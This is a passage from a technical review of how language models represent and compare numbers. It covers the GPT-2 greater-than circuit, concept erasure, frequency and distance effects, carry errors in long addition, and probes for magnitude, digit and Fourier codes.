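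Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the circuit's connections without patching. They traced the output of a single run back through the network and ranked the components that fed each receiver. They excluded layer 0 from the ranking because it contributes heavily to everything. Each of the four groups of connections they checked included at least one that ranked in the top four for its receiver. MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9. Some individual connections looked weak, though. For example, head 8.8 ranked 31st among the 60 sources of MLP 8. These ranks measure contribution, which can differ from causal effect.

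Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists how researchers have ablated published circuits, including this one, and no two methods are the same. Some later benchmarks also changed the task. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), the prompt describes a war that began in 1799, and the model has to choose between 1800 and 1840, with only 1800 counted as correct. Both years are greater than 1799, so the task tests whether the model can find the next year.

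The re-examinations support the broad route from attention heads to late MLPs, but suggest that the exact list of heads and connections is somewhat arbitrary. They don't help much in determining whether the model uses a memorised table or a generalised number representation, because they test where the computation happens, and either mechanism could operate there.

### What the attention heads pass on

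Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs. When a sentence gave 1732 as the start year, a typical head in the circuit raised the logit of the token 32 more than that of any other token. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the heads only identify the start year and that the MLPs perform the comparison.

Later work on head 9.1 complicates this division of labour. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports which tokens the head favours when its input is a number from 1 to 97. It favoured the following number in 87% of cases, compared with only 3% for the average head. It also favoured the input number itself in 59% of cases (both can be among its top choices). For number words, it favoured the following number in 91% of cases. So one of the main heads in the circuit already shifts the answer upwards before the late MLPs make any comparison.

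Gould and colleagues had found heads like this in many models and called them successor heads. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports that they move numbers, months and days on to the next item, and that the number codes they use contain features that repeat every ten. The heads' weights also favour larger numbers over smaller ones. This is some evidence for a shared number code, because separate memorised lists would not require common features. But a head that adds one isn't comparing two numbers, and a preference for larger numbers could come from text in which numbers usually increase.

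In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the greater-than task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. The ability appeared soon after about two billion tokens, around the same time as successor heads and induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. Models with more than 160 million parameters learned the task no faster than the one with 160 million. Later in training, the successor behaviour weakened but performance on the task did not. Either fewer heads were contributing more, or other components had taken over part of their role.

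### Removing the year code

The heads' outputs have the kind of order a number representation needs. Hanna and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to GPT-2's internal states on 97 sentences, one for each start year. When plotted along the top two directions, the inputs to MLP 8 lie on a curve in order of start year. The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, show the same order, but those of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, don't. GPT-2's embeddings for the two-digit numbers are already in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster.

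Hanna and colleagues removed the PCA directions to test whether the model uses this order, and performance hardly changed. But PCA picks the directions with the most variation, and the model may rely on others.

They also tried LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). This method takes a set of states with labels and makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, after which no linear model can predict the labels better than a constant guess. The formula is

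LEACE(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average state. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes all covariance between state and label. When the labels are categories, this is the same as giving every category the same average state.

After Hanna and colleagues erased the start year from the heads' outputs in this way, the probability difference was still 64.7%. They took this as a sign that the ordered code may not fully explain the model's ability. How much the result counts against a number representation depends on what information the erasure left in those outputs.

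What LEACE removes depends heavily on the labels, which Hanna and colleagues don't specify. If the label is the year as a single number, LEACE removes only one direction, but the curve in the PCA plot spans two dimensions. If one coordinate rises steadily from 02 to 98 and the other is highest in the middle of the century, the erasure removes the first and keeps the second, because the second has almost no covariance with the year. A code for the last digit would survive too, since the correlation between a two-digit number and its last digit is only about 0.1. MLPs are non-linear and could combine what remains into a usable start year.

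If each of the 97 years is its own category, LEACE can remove up to 96 directions. An attention head in GPT-2 small writes in only 64, so the erasure might remove almost all the variation with year from the head's output. In that case the model must have got the year from somewhere else, perhaps from heads to which Hanna and colleagues had not applied LEACE.

The score of 64.7% suggests that the late MLPs still received the start year in some form. If they had instead treated every sentence as if it began in year 50 and spread the probability over the next 20 years, the probability difference would have been about 20%. Without any information about the start year, a model could reach 64.7% only if its predicted end years averaged around 82. That isn't impossible, and the cutoff sharpness after erasure would have settled the question, but Hanna and colleagues give only the probability difference.

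The guarantee also covers only the average error of a prediction, while a comparison needs a ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two groups have the same average, a linear score can still rank their members better than chance. Later layers can also turn non-linear traces of a concept back into a linear code. Belrose and colleagues therefore recommend erasing the concept at every layer in turn, refitting the method each time. When they erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. In BERT, an older model, erasing at a single layer had little effect at most layers.

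Even a large drop would not have distinguished a lookup table from a magnitude code, because a lookup table also needs the start year to find the right row. Erasing every trace of the year would disable both. An experiment could distinguish them by removing or changing the magnitude while leaving the number's identity intact. Researchers have since found magnitude directions in Qwen models that do affect comparisons.

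### Inside MLP 10

MLP 10 has the largest direct effect on the answer, so Hanna and colleagues examined its 3,072 neurons. They patched the direct route from each neuron to the logits, one at a time, and most patches made almost no difference.

The most important neurons have different effects. The third most important adds nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The fourth raises the scores of late end years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers the scores of all end years when the start year falls in the last ten or so years of the century, where few right answers remain. None of these neurons computes greater-than alone, but the top ten together compute a rough version of it. The top 100 or 200 compute a clearer version, with a consistent step between the start year YY and YY + 1.

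The logit lens omits the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before the unembedding, which could distort these results. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by patching the neurons and measuring the change in the actual logits. The patterns differed only in scale.

A single neuron affects many start years and many end years at once, so these neurons don't look like a table with a separate entry for each pair of years. None of the neurons described looks like a plain measure of magnitude either. A neuron that is inactive from 10 to 50 fits better with a bag of heuristics or a compressed table. However, ten neurons are only a small sample of the layer, and the fourth neuron's constant preference for late years would be useful to any of the mechanisms.

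Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, analysed MLP 10 with a different tool, a transcoder. This is a wide substitute layer trained to imitate an MLP while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. They ran it on 100 sentences of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and, like Hanna and colleagues, traced the input of MLP 10 back to head 9.1. The features that varied most between sentences responded to start years in a certain range, raising the model's scores for later years and lowering them for earlier ones.

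They then kept only the top few features, or the top few neurons, and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raises all end years equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that MLP 10 may work approximately like this, with a small set of features that each cover a range of years. If so, it uses an intermediate mechanism. But the ranges may be an artefact of transcoder training, which penalises activity and so favours features that stay inactive on most inputs. This training might split a smooth magnitude code, which is active for every year, into overlapping ranges. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder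 features are effectively single neurons, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. Hanna's third neuron, which no one trained to be sparse, also has a limited range.

The greater-than circuit appears to draw on components that GPT-2 uses for years in general, not only in sentences about wars. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a way to split the output weights of GPT-2's MLPs into units and rank them by their importance for greater-than. The highest-ranked unit in layer 10 responded to years in ordinary Wikipedia text, as in "published in 1758". The unit descriptions are rough labels, since GPT-5.5 wrote each one from 20 passages.

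### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Hanna and colleagues tried the circuit on other prompts. They measured how much of GPT-2's performance remained when they ablated every connection outside the original circuit:

| Prompt, with 32 as the example | GPT-2's continuation | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Above 32, as it should be | Recovers 98.8% |
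| "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Above 32, as it should be | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Above 32, as it should be | Recovers 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Above 32, which is wrong | Recovers over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Above 32, which is wrong | Recovers over 90% |
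| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 again | Not in use |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16" | Spread evenly around 32 | Not in use |

In the rising sequence, GPT-2 also uses MLP 7 and two more heads. With these added, the circuit recovered 90.3% of the model's performance. GPT-2 had trouble with exact steps as well. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it tended to add one instead of two, and it again used components outside the circuit.

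The necklace prompt is the best evidence here for a general mechanism, because its numbers are prices and the sentence has nothing to do with time. The evidence is still limited. All of these prompts use the same two-digit tokens after a separate century token, so none of them tests the mechanism on a number it had not already handled.

GPT-2 may also use the circuit almost by default. Hanna and colleagues gave it random sequences of four-digit numbers from the same century, in which any continuation is reasonable. After short sequences, the model mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers grew with the length of the sequence and reached half at 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit was also responsible for the preference for larger numbers. If GPT-2 tends to choose a larger number whenever the prompt gives it few other cues, its success with the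 necklace example is weaker evidence that it understands price ranges.

GPT-2 also runs the circuit when the sentence gives the end year first, and gets the answer wrong. Patching the circuit with 01 improves the score in this case, because it stops the circuit from pushing the answer upwards. GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit for "1732 is smaller than 17", although the circuit would have given a right answer. Whether GPT-2 uses the circuit therefore depends on the form of the sentence and only loosely on its meaning.

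### "Something in between the two"

Hanna and colleagues do not treat their circuit as proof of a number representation, and point out that it could still work internally as a lookup table. If so, the circuit would transfer to other prompts only because their context activates the table, and the errors on reversed sentences would occur because the context activates it by mistake.

They doubt that GPT-2 has a general ability because they found no causal evidence that the ordered year codes play a role, and because the model can't handle related operations such as "less than" or "equal to". They also doubt that it simply memorised the answers, because it detects, though imperfectly, that a sentence calls for a greater number, finds the number to compare with, and passes it to a dedicated mechanism. They conclude that the mechanism is "something in between the two".

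Their first reason is the weaker one, because the erasure probably left the MLPs with a usable start year. The second is better evidence of GPT-2's general competence than of its number code. Evidence from the neurons and transcoder features, most of which came later, supports the verdict more firmly. It makes a table with a separate entry for every pair very unlikely and suggests that components that each cover a range of years carry out much of MLP 10's computation. It doesn't show whether those components take their input from a shared magnitude code or from a separate code for each year.

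Some later descriptions are more confident than the original. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses the circuit as a reference answer for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, states that MLPs 8 to 11 "implement the mathematical comparison operation". In the 2024 Pythia study, however, Tigges and colleagues, including Hanna himself, wrote that researchers still poorly understood what general behaviour, if any, the MLPs and neurons in this task have.

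## What patterns of right and wrong answers show

Researchers can study which numbers a model gets wrong instead of tracing a circuit, because a table of answers, a magnitude code and a digit-by-digit rule produce different errors. This method works even for commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Frequent and rare numbers

A model that stores each answer separately should do best on problems that occur often in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on three open models, the largest of which, GPT-J-6B, has six billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in it.

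They gave the models a few worked examples and then a question such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They sorted the problems by frequency and calculated

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples, GPT-J-6B had these results (accuracy in percent, gaps in percentage points):

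| Task | Accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by how often both numbers occur together | Gap by how often the first number and the answer occur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them. It still did over 20 points better when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. More worked examples didn't help much. With 16 of them, the multiplication gap was still 73.3 points. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on 23 and 24, and they question how far these models generalise beyond their training text.

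Stored facts would explain the result well, particularly the large gap for numbers that often occur near the right answer. But the model may also just have better representations of frequent numbers, since training can improve the representation of 24 on any sentence that contains 24, even one unrelated to multiplication.

Pair counts could separate these explanations if the frequency of each single number were held fixed, but it varied in these tests, and common numbers form common pairs. The groups of pairs also differ in their second numbers, some of which, such as 2 and 10, are easy to multiply by. That difference alone could make the gap for pairs larger.

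Number size is another complication, because smaller numbers tend to be both more frequent in text and easier to multiply. A model could therefore do better on frequent numbers simply because they are small. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as n^−0.77, so 10 should occur about six times as often as 99.

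The same problem affects GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that rewrites school word problems with new details. A model that does worse on the rewritten problems may have memorised the originals, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports that the rewritten problems also contain larger numbers. For the small model phi-2, the odds ratio for larger numbers was between 0.66 and 0.76 in three text formats, and 0.90 and 1.00 in two code formats. A value below 1 means fewer right answers. This is consistent with larger numbers mainly making the calculation harder, since a program can do the calculation in the code formats.

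In one of Razeghi's tasks, converting decades to years, GPT-J-6B was nearly perfect after eight examples, with almost no gap between rare and frequent numbers. The task only requires adding a zero, so the model could apply a simple rule to numbers whose multiplication facts it hadn't learned well. The frequency results are therefore good evidence that these older models multiplied some numbers better than others, but weak evidence that they looked up answers. The results also don't cover comparing numbers, which requires much less information about each number than multiplying does.

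### Close numbers

In 1967, the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer asked students at Stanford to pick the larger of two digits. As *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) recounts, the students took longer and made slightly more errors when the digits were close. This is the distance effect. Moyer and Landauer described the response times with a formula in which the time depends on

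log(larger number / (larger number − smaller number)).

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.12 for 1 against 9, 0.69 for 1 against 2, and 2.2 for 8 against 9. The last two pairs are equally far apart, but the larger digits take longer to compare, which psychologists call the size effect. The usual explanation is a noisy mental number line, on which the codes for 8 and 9 overlap more than those for 1 and 2.

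In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects in six small models, including GPT-2. They measured how similar a model's internal states were for each pair of numbers from 1 to 9, rather than asking the model to compare them, and assumed that a more similar pair would take longer to tell apart. Similarity fell almost in a straight line as the distance between the numbers grew. The line accounted for 95% of the variation on average, and for 98.6% in GPT-2 when the numbers were written as digits.

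Those fits look better than they are because each line had to pass through only eight averages, one for each distance from 1 to 8. Averaging hides the differences between pairs of numbers the same distance apart. When Shah and colleagues arranged GPT-2's numbers along a single line, 2 was too far from 1, and 9 was very far from 8. Their study found ordered codes for numbers, though it is often described as finding a distance effect in language models. Both their study and Hanna's work on GPT-2 had difficulty showing that the model uses such codes to compare numbers.

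A model's answers can be too good to reveal how it compares numbers. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 was so certain when it compared two numbers directly that no distance effect could appear. The effect does appear with harder questions. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, where the numbers have units of measurement, all seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models became gradually less accurate as the two quantities got closer.

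The distance effect also appears with things other than numerals. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested 22 models on five kinds of ranking covered in their training, such as cities by population. Accuracy was higher for items six ranks apart than for neighbours in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and ranking. When the models had to learn a ranking from the prompt, the effect usually reversed, with 15 of the 22 doing worse on distant items. This may be because a model has to link more facts from the prompt to connect distant items, whereas training has already given it a rough position for each city. If so, the distance effect depends partly on how the model learned the order.

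In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on sequences from randomly generated artificial systems, with no human text. They then prompted it with pairs of three-digit numerals, each pair followed by a 1 if the second number was larger and by another label if it wasn't. After 8,192 examples, the model's accuracy on new pairs was 0.97 when one number was half the other, but only 0.68 when their ratio was 14 to 15.

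This model cannot have used a full table of pairs, because the examples covered only about 1% of the 809,100 ordered pairs of different three-digit numbers and included none of the tested pairs. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare the falling accuracy to the distance effect in people.

However, a model could get almost the same two figures with a much cruder rule, by comparing only the first digits and guessing when they are equal. If one number is twice the other, their first digits always differ and the rule is always right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ in about 35% of pairs if the smaller numbers are spread evenly over the range. The rule gets those right, plus half of the other 65%, or about 67% in total. A model that doesn't represent overall magnitude could therefore show a strong distance effect.

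The model's counting gives some support to the digit explanation. When it read a list that counted up from 2, it learned to produce the next number exactly by the time the numbers reached three digits, as long as the step needed no carry. It learned steps with a carry, such as 1,239 to 1,240, by four digits, and carries across several nines by five. Every step adds the same amount, so these delays reflect how the numbers are written.

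### An objection from research on people

Psychologists disagree about whether the distance effect requires a number line, even in humans. In *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) propose that people store written numbers as separate items in a network, much as they store words. On this account, small numbers are easier to compare because they are more common, and numbers that are far apart are easier because people associate one with "small" and the other with "large". For the digits 1 to 9, this account and a noisy number line predict nearly the same pattern (the absolute correlation is 0.89), and both fitted the response times of 18 students about equally well.

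To distinguish between the accounts, Krajcsi and colleagues taught students new symbols for the numbers 1 to 9. When all the symbols appeared equally often, the distance effect remained but the size effect disappeared. When small numbers appeared more often, as they do in everyday life, the size effect returned. A number line that is noisier for larger values should produce a size effect however often each number appears.

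Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught students symbols for only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. In this set, 3 and 7 are neighbours even though they are four apart. When every pair appears equally often, 2 is the smaller number in 80% of its comparisons, 3 in 60% and 7 in 40%. If the distance effect comes from associations with "small" and "large", comparing 3 with 7 should be as hard as comparing 2 with 3.

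The association account explained 79% of the variation in response times, compared with 54% for the values. Both explained 71% of the variation in error rates, and in a repeat of the experiment the values explained error rates better. This seriously limits how far the result can be applied to language models, because tests of models usually measure errors.

Researchers who have replied to the objection so far accept much of it. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, ran the same kind of test with arrays of dots, leaving out the middle of the range. This time both errors and response times followed the actual number of dots. So people do seem to have an analogue code, but it is unclear whether they use it for written numbers.

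If one noisy number line causes both the size effect and the distance effect, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026) reports an experiment with 44 participants in which the two effects were closely related for dots but not for single digits. Among the 25 participants who individually showed both effects for digits, however, the relationship was nearly as close as for dots. Garsmeur and colleagues suggest that people may differ in the system they use.

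Krajcsi's results weaken the inference from a distance effect to an analogue magnitude, but they don't support a separate stored answer for each pair. A language model could give each number a score for how strongly it goes with "large", and compare two numbers by comparing their scores. These scores would still be a number representation, but their spacing would follow the statistics of the training text instead of the numbers' values, so 3 and 7 would be close together if the text rarely contained the numbers between them.

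A compressed table also confuses numbers that are close together, so the distance effect is evidence mainly against a full table and against a digit rule that works perfectly.

### Long sums and carries

Long numbers are a harder test for memory. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding two random numbers of equal length. The models were told to write only the answer, and each was given 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code.

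No model can have stored these sums of 20-digit numbers, because there are nearly 10^40 possible pairs and a random one will almost certainly never have appeared in any text. A single magnitude code wouldn't be enough either, because a code accurate to within 1% would give only roughly the first two digits of the sum. The model must combine smaller pieces to get the correct answers.

Most of the errors occurred where those pieces meet. Bie and colleagues describe two main types:

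- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways. It might treat 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456.
- In a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Nearly two thirds of the wrong answers from GPT-5 (62.9%) were of one type or the other. The share was higher for Claude Opus 4.1, at 87.9%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 92.4%.

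How models misalign numbers depends on their tokenizers. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which process digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma 3, which process one digit at a time, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes and was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token. A digit table with a place-value rule would produce these shifts if it matched the wrong places. A representation of a number's overall size would protect a model from such errors, because shifting a number by one place makes it ten times larger.

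Close carries are harder to interpret. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for a carry before it writes the columns that cause it. The sum 1,446 + 1,553 is 2,999, but 1,446 + 1,554 is 3,000, so the first digit depends on the last column. If the model estimates the size of what is still to come, small errors will lead it to confuse a 9 with a 10 far more often than a 5 with a 15, which would be a kind of distance effect inside a column. But a rule that uses exact digits and looks only one column ahead would fail in similar places, because two digits that add up to 9 produce a carry only if the next column does. Bie and colleagues note that Baeumel and colleagues, in earlier work on smaller models, attributed such errors to this limited lookahead.

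Either way, the errors fit a mechanism that combines exact digits with imperfect handling of carries, much like the two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The carry errors also seem to be largely independent. If so, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, it would get 74% of sums with 15 close carries right. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15, which were typically about 75 digits long, by counting how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B especially well. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted on the last close carry.

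This pattern suggests that a model reuses one unreliable step throughout a sum. If it had stored only some combinations of digits, it should fail consistently on the others. Repeatedly testing the same digits in different positions could check this. The results cover the whole process of writing an answer, which takes many forward passes, so they are weaker evidence about what happens within a single pass.

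### Decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9

In 2024, users of several chatbots noticed that the models ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Related errors persisted in the next generation of models. Bie and colleagues cite a 2025 forum report that a GPT-5 chat model could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11.

When a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the obvious explanation is that it treats the digits after the point as a whole number, and 11 is larger than 9. This rule correctly orders software versions and the sections of a book, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. A model with a perfect magnitude code for whole numbers would make the same mistake if it applied the code separately to the parts on either side of the point. The error does show that, on such a prompt, the model isn't relying on an accurate code for the value of the whole decimal. It also isn't using a digit table that lines up the decimal places correctly,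 because that would compare the tenths digits, 1 and 9, before the hundredths.

So the decimal error fits an intermediate mechanism in which models read numbers one way as quantities and another way as labels, depending on context. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* supports this reading. It reports that models judge how similar two numbers are by a mix of numerical closeness and the similarity of the written strings. Part of the ordering for labels could therefore affect a question about quantities, though the study didn't test the decimal error itself.

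### What errors alone cannot separate

A model can apparently have an ordered representation of quantities and still answer wrongly because it fails to use it. Cacioli asked two models of similar size, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which of two quantities was larger, sometimes in different notations. Llama needed a difference of about 20% to choose reliably, which is within the human range. Mistral showed no such pattern, although the number representations in both models had a similar, roughly logarithmic spacing. Both models also had ordered representations of durations and distances, but performed at chance when comparing them.

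People can also use different methods to compare the same numbers. Garsmeur and colleagues showed people two decimals side by side whose first digits after the point differed by one. People answered faster for closer pairs like 0.49 and 0.51 than for pairs like 0.48 and 0.56, apparently because they compared the digits separately. When they compared each decimal with a fixed 0.55 instead, they showed the ordinary distance effect, answering faster when the values were further apart. Results averaged over both tasks would not accurately describe either method.

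Asking a model which of two numbers is larger could help test how it compares them. A model that uses a magnitude code should have more trouble with 49 and 51 than with 48 and 56, because 49 and 51 are closer together, while a model that compares first digits should do equally well on both pairs. Even a clear result in favour of the digit rule wouldn't fully settle the question, because the model could use either a small table or a code for size to tell that 4 is less than 5.

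## What can be read from a model's number codes

If a model can correctly compare 4 and 5, its internal states for the two digits must differ in a way that affects the answer. Researchers have trained probes to find how the states for different numbers are arranged. They have reported a line ordered by size, a separate code for each decimal digit, and a set of waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers.

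### A line ordered by size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, asked LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B to add numbers of two to ten digits. At each layer they fitted a linear regression to predict log₂ of a number from the model's state. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values, even in the first layer. "Linearly" in the title means a weighted sum of the state's entries gives the number's logarithm, not that the numbers are evenly spaced.

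This correlation is weaker evidence for a magnitude code than it looks. Both models split numbers into single digits, and on this range a probe that used only the number of digits would already explain about 99% of the variation in log₂. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe's predictions were much the same for all numbers with the same digit count, but by layer 10 they followed the actual values closely. Still, the probes came within 1% of the right number less than half the time at every layer, and non-linear probes did no better.

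A regression is fitted to a quantity the researcher chooses. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) instead used PCA, which ignores the numbers' values. They took numbers from bands around successive powers of ten and measured the gaps between the bands. Each gap would be ten times the previous one on an evenly spaced line, and all gaps would be equal on a logarithmic line. In six models, the fitted ratio between successive gaps was between 0.54 and 1.33, which is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. When they instead searched for the direction that best matched the numbers' values, the ratio rose in every model, reaching about 15 in Mistral-7B. How evenly spaced a model's numbers appear therefore depends partly on the method.

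The numbers were well ordered in five of the six models, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.41 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The correlation was 0.11 in GPT-2 Large but 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B. Letter strings have no magnitude, so length may account for much of the ordering in those two models.

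Length can't fully explain the results in every case. Cacioli compared the states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, nearly all of which are single tokens in Llama 3. Size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55–63% of the differences between states, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. Cacioli also points out that a logarithmic curve is almost straight over short ranges, so a linear probe can succeed on it.

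The line is much less clear in ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged the states of two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B for numbers of each order of magnitude in web text. They needed four or five directions to capture 90% of the variation between these averages, and the numbers showed no clear order along them. Some sparse autoencoder features in the Gemma models responded to particular sizes, but none of the top 20 rose or fell steadily with size. For the column of a table or the nesting depth of brackets, a single direction captured over 90% of the variation. A single direction doesn't guarantee a proper scale, though, since in Gemma-2-2B bracket depth 0 was far from the rest, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical.

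### Separate digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to place each digit on a circle. For a digit t in base b, the target is

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)),

so in base 10 the digits sit 36° apart, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B.

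Accuracy fell below 1% when the whole value was put on one circle with 2,000 positions. This shows only that such a code would be imprecise, since neighbouring numbers would be 0.18° apart. Other small bases are a fairer comparison, because base 9 or base 11 needs about the same precision as base 10. Accuracy in other bases was typically no more than 20%. Llama 3 reads 375 as a single token, so it must have learned the three digits from the way text uses that token.

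A model with a readable digit code could use a digit table with a place-value rule. The errors of Llama 3 8B also fit such a table better than a noisy magnitude line. When Levy and Geva asked it to compare numbers that differ in a single digit, it was right for 94% of pairs that differ in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds, although pairs that differ in the hundreds are the furthest apart. But a circular code makes digits harder to compare because 9 sits next to 0, and no single direction puts all ten digits in order. The model would still need a small table or some other non-linear step to find that 9 is larger than 0.

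### Waves with several periods

The digit circle is one example of a Fourier feature. For a number n and a period T, the feature is the pair

φ(n, T) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

A period of 10 means that the pair goes once round the circle every ten numbers. For 32, that is 3.2 turns, which leaves it at 0.2 of a turn, or 72°. The table gives the features of 32 and 42 for four periods:

| Period | Angle for 32 | Feature of 32 | Feature of 42 |
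|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 10 | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| 100 | 115.2° | (−0.43, 0.90) | (−0.88, 0.48) |

Waves with periods 2 and 5 are enough to determine a number's last digit. For example, a number that is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 2. These waves can't distinguish 32 from 42, so they can't show which is larger. A model that compares numbers also needs waves with longer periods or some other code for size.

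Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that compresses a number's embedding to 100 values and matches them against learned mixtures of sines and cosines, computed for every candidate from 0 to 999. The probe had to pick a number, such as 457, from the thousand candidates without having seen its embedding in training. It did so with near-perfect accuracy for most models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and beat linear, logarithmic and binary versions. On shuffled embeddings its accuracy was zero. In most of these models, the number embeddings therefore follow a shared pattern rather than being a thousand unrelated entries.

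OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings barely show the wave pattern, and the wave probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Evidently, a model can do accurate arithmetic without clear waves in its embeddings.

Later, in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues extended the probes to numbers in sentences about dates, medicine and cooking. They recovered over 90% of the numbers from most layers of six models. A probe fitted to one middle layer also worked on the others, which suggests the code stays much the same through the network. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary sentences. Many results on number codes, including those of Zhu and colleagues, come from artificial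 prompts.

### Several codes in one state

The residual stream is a sum, so one state can contain several codes along different directions. A simple example with a magnitude line and a last-digit circle is

h(n) = log₁₀(n) · m + cos(2πn/10) · u + sin(2πn/10) · v + everything else,

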